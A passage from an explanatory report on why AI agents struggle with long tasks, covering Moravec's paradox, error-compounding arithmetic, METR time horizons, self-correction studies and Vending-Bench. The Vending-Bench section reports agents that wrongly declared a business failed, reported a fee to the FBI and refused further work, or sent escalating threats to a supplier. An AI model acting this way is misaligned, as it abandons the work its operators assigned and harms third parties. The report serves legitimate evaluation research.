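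This makes it a mistake to compare evolution with the training of a neural network. On Erdil's account evolution designed the network and its learning method, and the training takes place within one lifetime. He estimates how much computation that training involves:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds (about thirty years) = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is at the bottom of this range. Erdil judged that the leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least as much computation as a brain, and far more data. They still did many things worse than people, so the brain must learn those things by better methods.

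If he is right, the part of Moravec's theory that predicted a date no longer applies, because better learning methods, unlike computing power, have no steady price trend to extrapolate.

Erdil expects the brain's best methods in skills that are old and that bring more surviving offspring when done better. Age matters because selection is slow. Even a trait as useful to bacteria as antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to spread in a laboratory. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from signalling well when its companions can't follow. Abstract reasoning is too new. Erdil concedes that the extra time older skills had would have made no difference if selection had reached the best possible design early.

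Data also matters in his account, because machines can make up for worse methods with far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime. This is partly why they learned to write English before they learned to do housework.

Erdil then explains that the paradox surprises people because they judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. People differ little in the things that natural selection has optimized most, so those things look easy. Nobody has a metabolism ten times more efficient than a neighbour's for genetic reasons, while one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. Erdil therefore expects machines to learn a task earlier when the gap between the median person and the best is wider, provided the people compared have had the same amount of training. He treats this gap as one signal among many.

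On these grounds he expected early automation of the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, novels, music and digital art, and parts of senior management. He expected the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. The forecast about mathematics has held up well. Epoch AI found that in August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose AI use. But models were already good at mathematics and code when Erdil wrote, so someone could have made much the same list without an evolutionary argument.

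### From furniture to agency

The jobs on Erdil's 2024 hard list all depended on perception and dexterity. In 2025 he extended the argument to office work in a podcast with Matthew Barnett, a colleague at Epoch who expected much faster progress. Both accepted the spread test. Erdil's example was chess, where programs needed something like a 100,000-fold gain in computing power and software to go from club player to world champion. Human brains don't differ by anything like that much in size or energy use, so such a wide gap in skill between people suggests that natural selection never acted on chess ability. Barnett's example was assembling IKEA furniture, which most adults can do but hardly anyone does brilliantly.

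Erdil classed agency, like tasks involving furniture, as easy for people but hard for AI. He used the word to mean executive function, changing a plan when circumstances change, and doing simple tasks with reasonable competence. Almost everyone can do these things to some extent, so people forget that they are abilities.

His main evidence that machines lacked them came from a children's video game. Anthropic's model Claude got stuck in a cave called Mt Moon while playing Pokémon Red, for 72 hours in one of Erdil's accounts and 48 in another. The internet is full of walkthroughs for the game, and Claude could probably have given another player decent advice on getting out, but it didn't act on that information. Erdil also described failures of error recovery. When a model went through the wrong door and came out somewhere unexpected, he said, it often concluded that the game was broken instead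 of revising its idea of where it was. Barnett had seen failures of persistence in Operator, OpenAI's agent for using a web browser, which kept looping through the same pages.

Some of Erdil's examples are short tasks. Colin Fraser, who publishes tests of what language models can't do, gave models a directory of numbered files, one of which held a password. He told them that if a file was empty, every file with a lower number was empty too. The password therefore had to be in the last file, since otherwise every file would be empty. Models opened files at random until they found it. In another puzzle, the password was equally likely to be in any of ten files, each look cost $1, and finding it paid $3. Searching until the password turns up costs $5.50 on average, so it makes sense not to play, but the models usually played and lost money.

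These puzzles are short, so Karpathy's complaint about length does not apply to them. Erdil therefore treated agency and coherence over a long context as separate abilities that models happened to lack at the same time. An agent could, for example, learn to keep track of a job for days and still open files at random.

One weakness of the extension is that, while chess players have ratings, Erdil offered no measure of how much people differ in agency. He relied on the impression that almost everyone has it, and added that some people have more than others.

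### Barnett's case for patches

Barnett agreed with nearly all of these observations but drew a more optimistic conclusion. Machines mastered games such as Go and StarCraft in the late 2010s, ordinary language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning in the mid-2020s. If only three or four such domains were left, machines would master them in 10 to 15 years at the same pace.

Erdil answered that those three had taken a billionfold growth in computing power, about nine orders of magnitude, and that the industry could manage only a little more than three further orders by 2030 before growth slowed. At the old rate, that would be enough for one more domain. He guessed it would be something other than agency, perhaps long context or the ability to work with images and sound as well as text. Barnett called this a very good point. Erdil also distrusted the count, because someone in 2010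 could have said just as plausibly that one or two things were missing. People notice some deficiencies only after machines have overcome others.

Barnett then noted that models kept beating benchmarks soon after people proposed them. He said that on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, models had gone from little better than guessing to beating human experts in about a year. He expected models to solve puzzles like Fraser's within a few years, and thought coherence over long periods might follow, though he admitted that people had been predicting that for a while. Erdil disagreed about the puzzles. He thought models solved the old ones and then failed on new ones that humans would find no harder.

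Barnett and Erdil's underlying disagreement was about transfer learning, or how far training on one kind of task helps with another. Before language models existed, Barnett would not have expected training on text to carry over so well to open-ended conversation, and that success made him hopeful about other tasks. After Erdil listed the models' limitations, Barnett asked, "why don't you just expect these things to be patched?" Erdil asked how one would extrapolate such a trend, and Barnett agreed that doing so relied heavily on intuition.

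Erdil's own method was not much better grounded. Over five years he had watched models go from worse than nearly all human programmers to among the best in programming competitions, but he saw some improvement in agency and no clear trend. He therefore fell back on estimating how much useful computation evolution might have done, which left him with a very wide range of dates. His median estimate for when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years was about 35 years away, compared with 10 to 15 years for Barnett.

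Erdil also made a concession that fits poorly with the evolutionary explanation. He thought it more than 80% likely that if someone from the future supplied a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) recording models as they made plans and carried them out, this could easily be enough to turn existing models into competent agents. If so, the models lack examples, as Physical Intelligence said of robot hands, and evolution explains only why people need fewer of them.

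### Easy in hindsight

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, April 2025) used the paradox to predict what AI systems would cost. Erdil estimated that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that OpenAI's Deep Research agent does. He expected the advantage to keep shrinking as machines took on work that the brain is better designed for. He therefore predicted that the first systems able to do all remote work would be neither especially fast nor cheap, and his median estimate for their arrival was about twenty years away. The three figures fit his theory, but they would also fit if new abilities simply appeared first in large, inefficient models that engineers later made more efficient.

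That month Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had left Epoch to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Patel pointed out that companies had taught language models to reason step by step with perhaps 1% more computation, and asked why agency shouldn't take as little.

Besiroglu replied that agency "might be easy in a similar sense". In three or five years, people might look back and find that whatever made it possible was fairly simple. But reasoning was easy to add only because the groundwork had already been done. A company trying to add it in 2015 would first have had to collect trillions of words of text, train a model on tens of thousands of processors and make that model fast enough to use. Besiroglu warned that agency might also need years of such preparation before it looked simple.

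Patel thought that language models already were the preparation. Erdil said people could have thought the same of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, until they tried its method on mathematics and got poor results. (DeepMind did get good results in 2024, by joining AlphaZero's method to a language model, which rather favours Patel.)

Erdil and Patel also argued about how small tasks add up to a job. Erdil expected agents to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025 but didn't think it would matter much. Patel thought the other things people do on a computer were made up of tasks like booking flights. Erdil answered that everything people do in the world is made up of body movements, and the hard part is combining them.

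### Is persistence an old skill?

The analogy with Moravec describes language models in 2024 and 2025 well. They answered questions that most graduates couldn't, but got lost in a children's game. Moravec had also listed common sense, along with vision, among the hard problems. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) objects that nobody has tested the paradox empirically and that it reflects what AI researchers find worth working on. Some of the pattern may come from the examples people choose to repeat, but Karpathy's remark about menial jobs doesn't depend on a cleverly chosen puzzle.

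The cause is more doubtful. Moravec's explanation works only if the skill is old, and Patel argued that long-term planning is recent. He said that animals can't book flights either, and that people differ from them in being able to make a long-term plan and carry it out. By Erdil's reasoning, machines should then learn this skill quickly. Erdil replied that animals do pursue long-term goals and already have many of the abilities a worker needs. He thought people had pulled ahead through language and culture, which gave them much better material to learn from. Patel countered that evolution had given the lion the goal of catching gazelles, and that nobody could put it in the Sahara and tell it to find lizards. Erdil said that the genome has little room for such things, and that a person without the relevant knowledge would do only slightly better there.

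The point about the genome doesn't settle this, since Erdil's own essay leaves room for basic instincts, and an urge to chase a certain kind of prey may not take up much space. Persistence, error recovery and staying on task also may not be equally old. A dog that loses a scent will search until it picks it up again, and a bird building a nest goes back for twigs hundreds of times, so persistence and error recovery of this kind must be ancient. Staying on task in a job means keeping to a goal that somebody else set that morning, within limits they also set. Other animals do little of that without a trainer, and people can't have done it in any detail before they had language.

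Moravec also expected old skills to run below awareness, but much of persistence is conscious. People write to-do lists and project plans, set alarms, and teach each other to check their work. They feel the effort of sticking at something dull, whereas seeing a chair takes no effort. Some of persistence is automatic, though. People don't decide to feel uneasy about an unsent letter, or to notice that they have walked down a corridor before. Claude's trouble in Mt Moon fits this division well, because Claude had the walkthrough, which people write down, but lacked the automatic part of persistence that goes unwritten. However, a shortage of training data would produce the same result whether the skill was old or new.

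### An afternoon and a year

Erdil's spread test can be applied to the question of whether people are about equally persistent. Erdil didn't compare tasks of different lengths, so the application that follows is not his, and it rests on everyday observation rather than measurements.

An afternoon of errands might include returning a kettle without the receipt, collecting a prescription, buying a present for a seven-year-old and getting home before the school bus. This takes perhaps fifty actions, and something usually goes wrong with one of them. Nearly every adult manages it, and the best are not much better than the median. By the spread test, selection has strongly shaped whatever abilities errands require, and machines should learn them late.

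It's hard to see how a machine could learn to finish a year-long project, such as writing a book or building a house, before it learned to get through an afternoon in which something goes wrong. Both take persistence, and the project is largely a succession of such afternoons. Yet the same test predicts that order. Few adults ever finish a year-long project, and those who do differ enormously in how fast and how well they do it. By that test, selection has barely touched the ability, and machines should learn it early, along with chess.

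Erdil's forecasts contain the same conflict. In 2024 he put parts of senior management on the early list because large organisations are new and managers vary so much, though he expected a shortage of data to be a particular problem there. In 2025 he said machines were learning long-term planning and execution slowly. Those skills are a large part of senior management. Newman, in Second Thoughts, had already raised the possibility that evolution didn't optimise people for complex, month-long projects, in which case AI might eventually surpass people at these, as it did at chess.

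Erdil's condition of equal training might make the test valid, but nobody can meet it. Adults have practised errands since childhood, while a working life has room for about forty year-long projects and most people attempt none. With equal practice, people might differ more at errands and less at projects, but it would take centuries to give anyone as much practice at writing books as they have had at going to the shops. Even large differences in ability would also hardly show in an errand like returning a kettle, because the result can't be improved once the kettle is back in the shop. And people abandon books and houses because they lose interest or run out of money, so an unfinished project is weak evidence that they weren't able to finish it.

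It may work better to split the ability in two. Errands and projects both require people to keep a goal in mind, notice mistakes and try something else, and these skills could be old and fairly uniform. Projects also require people to choose between approaches, schedule months of work and recognise when a plan has failed. People do these things badly enough that they invented calendars, deadlines and managers to help, so this second set of skills could well be recent. If so, machines would struggle for a long time with tasks that take an afternoon, then progress quickly to tasks that take years.

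Newman gives a reason to doubt that last step. Long projects are seldom repetitions of short ones. A robot that can assemble ten bookshelves can assemble twenty, but a programmer with two months might spend the first two weeks on prototypes, which may make no sense in a one-month job. If every increase in length requires new skills, there is no point after which further increases come easily.

Explanations that leave evolution out account more easily for the order. Second Thoughts points out that a model learning by trial and error gets roughly one bit of information from each attempt, which is whether it succeeded. At human speed, a month-long project of 160 working hours yields one such bit, while ten-minute tasks yield 960 in the same time. Consistent with this, The Decoder reports a later rule of Karpathy's that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to automate. Small errors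 also compound over a long run, whatever causes them. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Willison (2025), thought that much the same obstacles kept AI from doing high-quality mathematical research on its own and from doing many ordinary jobs. He listed long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and lack of training data.

All of these make a year-long task harder than one that takes an afternoon, and none of them depends on how long ago the skill evolved. Evolution may still explain why people need so few attempts to learn long tasks, since some people finish the first book they try to write. But a company that can produce and check millions of long practice tasks may not need its models to learn from so few attempts, and how soon it can produce and check that many has little to do with how long ago animals learned to persist.

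## Why small errors end long tasks, and what recovery changes

Long tasks can be much harder than short ones just because they have more steps at which something can go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the job. The agent then completes n steps with probability p to the power n. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, popularized this argument in March 2023 with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, basing each on the ones before it. LeCun reasoned that if every token has some chance of taking an answer off course, the chance that the answer stays correct shrinks exponentially with its length.

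To find how far an agent gets at a chosen success rate s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

n × ln(p) = ln(s), so n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

For even odds of success (s = 0.5), an agent with 99% step accuracy can take on a task of 0.693 ÷ 0.01005 = 69 steps, and one with 99.9% can take on 693. When errors are rare, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. If the task must succeed 80% of the time, the 99% agent can take on only 22 steps.

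| Step accuracy | Length at even odds | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Chance of finishing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 0.5% | practically zero |
| 99% | 69 steps | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 95% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 99.5% | 95% |

Now let the 99% agent repair 90% of its errors before they do any damage. It still makes one error in every 100 steps, but only a tenth of these survive, so it suffers a fatal error once in 1,000 steps:

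1% × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1%

An agent with 99% step accuracy that repairs 90% of its errors performs like one with 99.9% step accuracy. It has about a 50% chance of completing a 693-step task, whereas without repairs it would have the same chance at 69 steps. Repairing half of all errors doubles the length of task an agent can complete, and repairing 99% of them multiplies it by 100. If each repair takes ten extra steps, the 99% agent does only about 10% more work.

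Because of this arithmetic, persistence can seem absent for years and then appear quickly. An agent that makes a fatal error on 2% of steps finishes a 500-step job about once in 24,000 attempts. Halving the error rate raises the completion rate to 0.7%, which is still useless. Three more halvings raise it to 8%, 29% and then 54%. Over the same period, the agent's accuracy on single steps rises from 98% to just under 99.9%, so on a test of short questions it would look as if it had stopped improving. Better recovery has the same effect as fewer errors, and short questions may not test recovery at all.

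*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used LeCun's formula to argue for optimism. A model with a 50% chance of completing 64 steps has a step accuracy of 98.9%. To double that length it needs 99.5%, and to double it again, 99.7%. Each doubling takes a smaller gain in accuracy, so someone who looks only at short tests will underestimate the progress.

The formula doesn't settle whether models are doomed, because LeCun's argument leaves out repair and assumes that step accuracy stays the same from the first step to the last. If a model writes a 10,000-token proof and gets it right half the time, then either fewer than one token in 14,000 is a fatal mistake or the model repairs some of its mistakes along the way.

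### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues tested the second assumption with a task that needs almost no intelligence. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The dictionary supplied the knowledge and the named words supplied the plan, so a model could fail only at carrying out the plan. They judged each turn by whether the model had updated its own previous total correctly, so a model that made a mistake on turn 5 could still get turn 6 right.

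The researchers tested seven openly available models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in a network). They told the models to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best, the largest Qwen3 model, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until about turn 69.

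Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, which is surprising because the smaller models already knew how to do a single step. The benefit of size showed no sign of levelling off, though the researchers had at most four sizes from one family and did not try to fit a law to them. Sampling several answers from a small model and combining them didn't produce the same gain.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. Models may get worse as their context grows, whatever it contains, or they may be influenced by their own earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

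The experiments found both effects. When the record contained no errors, smaller models still did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, but models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. When Sinha and colleagues put errors into the record, accuracy fell further, even for the very large models. They call this self-conditioning, and think it happens because language models learn by predicting what is likely to come next, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely.

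Telling the models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. Deleting earlier turns from the record helped, and so did reasoning. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were equally accurate on turn 100 whether the record was entirely right or entirely wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for correct results, makes it less likely to continue whatever pattern it sees. They also found that the models' reasoning never referred to earlier answers, so the models may have stopped copying their mistakes without learning to repair them. The experiment could not have measured the benefit of repairs, because it counted a task as completed only if it contained no mistakes.

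Reasoning had an even larger effect when the researchers gave all the words in a single turn and looked for the longest list a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six words. With reasoning, the longest list was more than 100 words for DeepSeek's R1, 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If the simple formula holds, Gemini's result corresponds to a step accuracy of 99.8% and GPT-5's to 99.99%. An ordinary test of single sums would not separate these two models, even though GPT-5 could add up a list eighteen times as long.

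Adding numbers is an artificial task, and it is trivial for an agent with a calculator. A model can also split a sum into parts and add them in any order, which isn't possible when each step of a job depends on the last. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long jobs in the real world. But they also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including a simulated household and an online shop. The step counts are out of date, because all the leading companies have since replaced the 2025 models that were tested. The finding about size and reasoning is more likely to last, because it concerns how models go wrong rather than how often.

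### A half-life for agents

Real tasks don't come divided into countable steps, so METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, measures their length in human working time. It pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long each task takes, and gives the same tasks to agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

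Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation of METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. This is LeCun's argument with minutes in place of steps. The chance of success then decays like a radioactive element as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

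Ord's model makes a prediction that anyone can check. Whatever the half-life, the 80% horizon should be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon:

ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) = 0.322

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the METR paper that Ord analysed, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough, given the noisy data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

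People did not fit the constant-rate curve, completing about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that take 12 hours. Ord gives the curve's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but his own rule of squaring the success rate each time the length doubles gives 0.4%, so the gap is much wider than he thought. He suggested that people might be better at correcting failed parts of a task, or that the figures might mix people of different abilities.

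A constant failure rate does not fit the results for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 289 minutes, according to the announcement quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. A constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 0.322 × 289 = 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes on the same tasks. The 50% estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from 109 minutes to more than 20 hours, but even 109 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is still above the measured 27.

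Other models show the same mismatch. After METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were about 320 and 42 minutes, a ratio of 0.13. The ratios for the other models on the new set ranged from about 0.1 to 0.25. Agents fail at short tasks more often than Ord's model predicts from their results on long ones.

### What the mismatch may mean

One possibility is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number for how the failure rate changes over the course of a task. A value of 1 means the rate is constant, and a lower value means it falls. Hamilton got values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. He concluded that models improve during a task instead of accumulating errors, and he read the lower human value as a sign that people correct their errors better.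 Larger models had lower failure rates overall, but their rates did not fall faster as a task went on.

This persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a Weibull shape parameter close to the human one, which would explain its unusual pair of horizons. He was puzzled that its value was about the same as other models'. With a value of 0.6, the 80% horizon should be 0.15 times the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes, still well above the measured 27 minutes. The puzzle may come partly from the older set of tasks. Hamilton had rerun his analysis on METR's new data, where the ratio of 0.13 between the two horizons corresponds to a value of about 0.56.

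However, the same curve could appear even if the failure rate stayed constant within each task. Tasks of equal length aren't equally hard, and the long ones that an agent completes will mostly be the easy ones. Suppose that half of METR's tasks are so easy that Claude never fails them, and that on the other half it fails at a constant rate, with a half-life of 37 minutes. Its overall success rate would then be 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 289 minutes, as METR measured. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

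The real data look mixed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had varying results on the rest. METR usually makes six attempts at each task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would have succeeded on all six attempts for fewer than 2% of tasks.

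Length is also a poor guide to how hard a task is for a machine. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 models and found that it hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If the failure rate were constant, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on 2-minute tasks would succeed only 21% of the time on 30-minute tasks. Because difficulty is nearly flat over this range, the 80% horizon is hard to estimate precisely for models whose success rate there is near 80%, since a slight change in success rate moves the horizon by many minutes. A commenter on METR's announcement noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the tasks of 2 to 4 hours but half of those of 4 to 16 hours. Most of the tasks in the shorter range were about cybersecurity, so their subject may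 have mattered more than their length.

METR's way of fitting the curve exaggerates the gap too. Its curve assumes that a capable model will almost never fail a very short task. When a model does fail one, the fitted curve flattens, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by counting every task under 15 minutes as passed. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. With other reasonable curves, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. If both of the largest changes applied to Claude Opus 4.5's original figures, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would be 0.29, not far from Ord's 0.322, but METR did not report that they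 do. Errors in the estimated lengths of tasks add further uncertainty, since people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that Hamilton's and METR's curves can't rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, however precisely anyone measures them. Repeated attempts at the same task can help test for one. If every task has its own constant failure rate, an agent should succeed twice in a row on a task as often as it succeeds once on tasks twice as long. Zhao found that for a typical leading model, two successes in a row were about as likely as one success on tasks only 30% to 45% longer. Success fell faster with task length than constant failure rates predict, which suggests that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on.

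This is the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion, but it is not much more secure. Zhao has to assume, among other things, that separate attempts are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. On METR's newer set, the result disappears when Zhao keeps only the tasks that people were timed on. Tasks may also get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. The paper is a preprint by one author, who relied on AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code. Zhao recommends observing the same task at several lengths. Sinha and colleagues' adding test comes close to that, and in it, models that answered immediately became less accurate as the run went on.

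The gap between 27 and 93 minutes is good evidence against one constant failure rate for all tasks, but weak evidence about whether agents recover from errors. An agent that repaired its mistakes well and one that merely found half the tasks easy could have the same two horizons. The uncertainty matters most for work that has to be right nearly every time. A constant failure rate would give Claude Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. Ord points out that Hamilton's and METR's curves fit the data about equally well but imply 99% horizons that differ by a factor of about twenty.

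### Noticing a mistake and repairing it

Early direct tests of recovery were discouraging. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to school mathematics problems without telling it whether they were right. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two, because it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

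The recovery calculation above left out the risk that an agent will spoil correct steps while checking its work. Checking helps only if the agent repairs more steps than it spoils, and when most steps are right, even a low rate of false alarms does a lot of harm. Suppose the 99% agent repairs 90% of its errors but also spoils 1% of the steps it had got right. Its fatal errors now come to 0.1% + 0.99% = 1.09% of steps, so it has an even chance of lasting 63 steps, slightly fewer than if it had never checked anything.

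Training can improve self-correction. In 2024 Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to teach a Gemini model to improve on its own first attempts at competition mathematics. Before the training, the model's accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. Afterwards, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%, though the model still left most of its wrong answers uncorrected.

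In 2025 Ken Tsui, an independent researcher, published *Self-Correction Bench*, which tests whether models fail to correct an error because they can't or because they don't notice it. He put the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, the 14 models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut this failure rate by 89.3%, to about 7%.

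This means a model goes from repairing about a third of the errors it knows how to fix to repairing more than nine tenths. By the recovery formula, the lower rate would make a run about 1.5 times as long as it would be with no repairs, and the higher rate about 14 times as long. Nobody should expect one word to help this much in a real job, because these errors were planted in text the model had only just written, whereas an agent may have to find a wrong figure fifty steps back. But the models already had most of the ability and were not using it, which supports Besiroglu's suggestion that whatever makes agency possible might look simple in hindsight.

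Tsui blames the training data. People correct themselves all the time but publish the corrected version. The example answers they write for models are usually correct from beginning to end, so they seldom show a mistake followed by its correction. Physical Intelligence gives a similar explanation for why robots were slow to learn to use their hands. Models trained by trial and error do see their own mistakes, and learn that correcting them is rewarded.

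Some jobs require an agent to catch more of its own mistakes than others. In a 2024 survey, Ryo Kamoi and colleagues concluded that models correct themselves well when they have reliable outside feedback, but found little good evidence that prompting alone was enough for most tasks. Programming supplies such feedback constantly, because a faulty program crashes or fails a test. METR describes its typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system, in which each repair exposes a new problem. Claude Opus 4.6 completes about half of its 12-hour tasks, which it could hardly do without repairing many of its own mistakes. Office work provides much less feedback. If an agent copies the wrong price into a quotation, no error message appears, and nobody may notice until the customer complains.

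An agent can't repair some mistakes even after it notices them. It can rewrite a faulty function, but it can't take back a sent email or restore a deleted file that had no backup. If a tenth of an agent's errors are irreparable, better recovery can make its runs at most ten times longer, and any further improvement has to come from making fewer errors.

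## Simple jobs over long runs, 2025 to 2026

METR's longest tasks are difficult as well as long, so an agent that fails one may lack the expertise. The restated paradox is about jobs that almost anyone could do. The most direct tests of it use steps that are easy for a person, such as ordering more cola or walking out of a town, but run for so long that length becomes the main difficulty.

### A vending machine run by email

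Andon Labs built the best-known test of this kind, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). It gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with twelve slots. The agent had to find wholesalers, order stock by email, set prices, collect the takings and pay a $2 daily fee. A helper program simulated the person restocking the machine. A language model wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculated each day's sales from the price, weather and day of the week.

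A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours. An agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it had a notepad and two databases for anything older. Backlund and Petersson ran nine models five times each and scored them on net worth at the end, counting unsold stock at cost. One person who had never seen the task also did it for five hours.

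| | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet easily beat the human on average, but only three of its five runs made money, and in the worst it sold nothing. Four of the nine models finished with less than they started with, on average. On average, every model stopped selling before the end of the run, whereas the human was still selling on the last day. The human played only once, so the result doesn't show how much people vary, though they thought bankruptcy was very unlikely however many times they played.

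Most breakdowns began with the same misunderstanding. A wholesaler's email gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had come and told the helper to restock, but they weren't due until later in the day, so the helper reported an error. A person would have checked again that afternoon. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead decided that the business had failed and declared it closed. When its account was still charged $2 a day, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime, then refused to do anything more. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It sent daily threats with shorter and shorter deadlines, until it was giving the supplier one second to pay. After a similar mistake, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its actions instead of using its tools.

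The original error in these runs was trivial, and the agents had hundreds of chances to correct it, but they failed to do so and then gave up on the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash did recover in one run, more than 800 messages after declaring that its business had failed. It reread an old email, noticed that the delivery had arrived after its attempt to restock, tried again and made some sales. Some agents also failed to persist when there was no crisis. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, its sales did not increase, because it tended to get stuck waiting for the next day.

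Backlund and Petersson looked at whether agents broke down when their context windows filled up, and concluded that they did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its window filled, on average, and Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, but it rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. Even the higher correlation wouldn't show that full windows cause breakdowns, because both dates are in simulated days, and an agent that does a lot each day will tend to reach both early. Changing the window's size was a better test. GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens than with 10,000, the opposite of what one would expect if it had been short of memory. In the typical breakdown, too, the agent had misread the delivery email rather than forgotten it.

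### A full year of trading

Andon Labs released *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version of the original, in November 2025. Each run lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods, others go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The agents also get better tools for notes and reminders. Their score is their bank balance at the end of the year.

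Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged $8,018. By September GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, and the best score had been rising by about $822 a month. In mid-November Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

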